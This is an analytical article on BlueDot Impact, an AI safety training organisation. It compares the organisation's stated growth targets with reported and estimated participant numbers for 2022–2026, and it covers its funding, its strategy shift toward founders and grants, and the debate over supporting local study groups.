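BlueDot hoped to reach these numbers mainly by running courses more often. It said that by the end of 2023 it could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with no extra staff. Automation saved much of the time. For example, moving a student to another discussion group had taken staff 5 to 10 minutes, but a new tool did it automatically and updated the calendar events and chat channels. Paid Teaching Fellows would lead most of the additional groups.

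At 400 students a round, BlueDot would need seven or eight rounds to train 3,000 people and twelve or thirteen to train 5,000. Meeting the 2025 goal would therefore take about one full-sized round a month.

BlueDot also expected to design five to ten new courses in 2025 and to open its teaching platform to local groups. It now offers four courses with discussion groups and one short introductory course, so if it did design that many, it has since dropped some of them.

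### What "Trained 3,500" means

On its history page, BlueDot Impact lists 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. It gives no number for 2025 and says only that it launched monthly courses that year. If 3,500 is the number for 2024 alone, BlueDot beat its target by 500.

The 3,500 figure for 2024 is almost certainly a running total. When BlueDot Impact merged its websites, apparently in 2025, it wrote that it had "grown to train 3,500 people across 110 countries". If 3,500 were the number for 2024 alone, adding the 900 for 2023 and at least 400 for 2022 would give at least 4,800 people by the end of 2024. In autumn 2025, shortly before an event on 17 November, BlueDot Impact put its total since 2022 at "over 5,000". Only about 200 people would then have taken a course in most of 2025, although the governance Fast-Track alone had 120 places.

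If BlueDot had trained 3,500 people in total by the end of 2024, the number for that year depends on how many it had trained before. Its yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1,300, which leaves 2,200 for 2024. But in its review of 2023, BlueDot had already claimed over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses, plus 100 people on the pandemics course, which leaves about 1,400. In early 2025, an organiser of local AI safety groups put the number of participants in 2024 at about 2,500, which is higher than both figures but still below 3,000.

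None of these totals is precise. In June 2024 BlueDot counted 2,000 people from 120 countries, but by the time it had trained 3,500 people, it counted only 110 countries.

The cost per student probably fell less than planned too. If BlueDot spent the full £1.65 million in 2024 and trained 1,400 to 2,200 people, it spent £750 to £1,180 per person. BlueDot has not published the actual cost, and it may well have spent less, since fewer students need fewer paid facilitators.

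### 2025 and the jump to 10,000

The next total after 5,000 is over 6,000, given in BlueDot Impact's job advert *Head of Operations*. The advert probably dates from around the end of 2025, because BlueDot was about to open its San Francisco office in the first quarter of 2026. BlueDot's profile on a recruitment site gives a total of over 7,000 and is most likely from early 2026, because BlueDot had staff in San Francisco by then. The total had passed 10,000 by November.

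On these figures, BlueDot trained between 2,500 and 3,500 people in 2025. Its goal was 5,000, which would have required a total of about 8,500 by the end of the year.

| Year | Plan of June 2024 | BlueDot's history page | Estimate from the running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800 (already trained) | 900 | not calculated |
| 2024 | about 3,000 | 3,500, almost certainly a running total | 1,400–2,200 |
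| 2025 | about 5,000 | no number | 2,500–3,500 |
| 2026 | no number | over 10,000, a running total | at least 3,000–4,000 by November |

The main weakness of these estimates is that BlueDot updates its totals unevenly. BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, the invitation to an event on 23 February 2026, still gave the total as "over 5,000". If the totals of 6,000 and 7,000 were also out of date when BlueDot published them, it trained more people in 2025 than the table shows and fewer in 2026. But the 7,000 total would have to be at least 1,500 too low for BlueDot to have met its 2025 goal.

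The apparently sudden rise to 10,000 in 2026 probably came from BlueDot's courses with discussion groups, rather than from starting to count people on The Future of AI, its self-paced introduction of about two hours. On its history page, BlueDot ties the 10,000 to the courses with discussion groups. Reaching it would have meant training 3,000 to 4,000 people in eleven months, only somewhat faster than the estimated pace for 2025. In groups of eight, that is about 34 to 45 new groups a month across four courses, which seems feasible for an organisation whose staff had more than doubled.

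Double counting is more likely to have inflated the total. BlueDot says most people now start with its AGI Strategy course and then take a more specialised one, such as Frontier AI Governance. The 2024 courses had no such sequence, so if BlueDot counts these people twice, the number of different people has grown more slowly than the total.

If BlueDot had met both yearly goals, it would have reached roughly 9,300 to 10,100 people by the end of 2025. It passed 10,000 in 2026, so it reached about the planned total up to a year late.

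BlueDot has not explained the delay. Its small staff may be part of the reason. One of its co-founders described a six-person team in early 2025, and BlueDot had only four staff later that year before it began hiring again. The team was also replacing most of its courses. Monthly launches also seem to have come late, since BlueDot planned them for 2024 but lists them under 2025 in its history.

### The money behind the growth

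Most of the BlueDot funding whose source is public came from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. It first supported the work in June 2022, two months before BlueDot's founding date, and recommended a further £300,000 in June 2023. Another £1,220,321 (about $1.5 million) followed a month later, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2023), a grant record from the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

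In August 2024, two months after BlueDot appealed for $5 million, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £3,867,018 (about $4.98 million) over two years. Open Philanthropy later cut the grant by half, and since a change in February 2025, Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024) has listed the amount as $2,468,511. Neither funder's page gives a reason for the cut. BlueDot's history page still says "Raised $5M" for 2024, which matches the original amount.

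Open Philanthropy remained confident in BlueDot despite the cut. In mid-2025 it recommended $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about $8.5 million a year, whereas BlueDot had sought $5 million for its whole 2024–2026 budget.

BlueDot now reports having raised $71 million in total. Its late-2025 post *Startup studio* put the total at $34 million, so it has raised about $37 million since then. BlueDot does not name the donors on its history page.

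The cost of a course can't be found by dividing $71 million by 10,000 people, which gives $7,100 each. BlueDot has presumably not spent all the money, and it has awarded $12.6 million, from this money or other funds, as grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

### A newer goal and a change of strategy

In the *Startup studio* post, BlueDot estimated that 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the world needs 100,000 by 2030. That is a goal for the whole field, and BlueDot did not say how many of those people it expected to train.

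Since then, BlueDot has focused more on what people do after a course. It began inviting promising founders from AGI Strategy to spend a week in its London office, and gave one new company £50,000. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* sums up the organisation's strategy as "making sure the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have capable owners". BlueDot now claims that 25% of its graduates find impactful jobs within six months of finishing a course.

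BlueDot's grants have also grown much larger. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for computing costs. BlueDot now offers up to $200,000 to someone leaving a job to work on AI safety. In 2024, it asked donors for as little as $200,000 to train 400 students.

BlueDot's current description of itself gives a numerical target only for staff, which it plans to increase from 20 to 50 within twelve months. Its last staffing plan was too optimistic. At the end of 2025, it had eight staff and expected to have more than 25 a year later.

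### Local groups outside the count

BlueDot's totals almost certainly leave out people who study its curricula with a local group. In mid-2024, BlueDot counted about 100 student groups, including ones at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. If each taught just one group of 12 people a year, they would add about 1,200 people a year. Twelve is the number of places on AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, which follows BlueDot's governance curriculum in person in late 2026.

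BlueDot planned to open its platform to these groups in 2025, which would have changed this. Organisers were spending hundreds of hours on administration and often taught from old versions of the curriculum. A shared platform could have saved them work and let BlueDot collect data on their participants.

BlueDot gave up the idea. Jones, who worked there, explained that almost every group wanted something different, such as its own facilitators, in-person meetings or translated readings. BlueDot had built its software for its own courses and couldn't easily separate the parts a group needed. When a facilitator fell ill, staff also had to coordinate with the group's organisers, so on small courses BlueDot's help could create more work than it saved.

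BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses (2026)* allows groups to use and adapt the materials without asking permission, if they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as BlueDot's own. Groups can run most of BlueDot's software themselves, but BlueDot won't host it for them. BlueDot asks groups to email it the number of people who finished, but has not published the numbers they reported.

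Under an earlier version of the guide (BlueDot Impact, 2026), experienced facilitators could also propose an official group in their own city. BlueDot would pay the facilitator, and participants had to pass its normal selection. Those participants would presumably have counted towards BlueDot's total, but the version on its blog no longer includes this option.

In 2025 people in the field argued online about whether newcomers should simply take BlueDot's courses. The organiser who gave the 2,500 figure thought this advice discouraged people from starting local groups. The organiser said that, as of March 2025, BlueDot accepted 47% of applicants to its 12-week governance course and 28% to its alignment course. People who missed a deadline could wait months for the next round. Local organisers could take some of those who were rejected or waiting, and would also know who was hiring in a city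 such as Brussels.

One of BlueDot's co-founders largely agreed and said that a serious rival would push BlueDot to improve. A researcher was less convinced, having seen people recommend BlueDot's reading list far more often than its course. The researcher also said that AI safety wasn't a local problem, except for governance. People who want to work on AI policy usually have to understand a particular government, so a local governance group may offer something that an international online course can't.

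Jones and the organiser disagreed about how willing groups would be to accept a standard course. Jones argued that if a group was happy with one, its members could just take BlueDot's. The organiser replied that many groups would accept a standard course if they couldn't otherwise run one, and pointed to a volunteer project that had already coordinated such courses for several groups.

That project, AI Safety Collab (2025), offered local groups a shared programme from August to October 2025, with BlueDot's curriculum for its governance track. Its announcement reported a 63% completion rate for earlier rounds but did not define completion. The project shows that at least some groups will accept a common format, but it isn't evidence that BlueDot could have supported 100 of them with a team of six.
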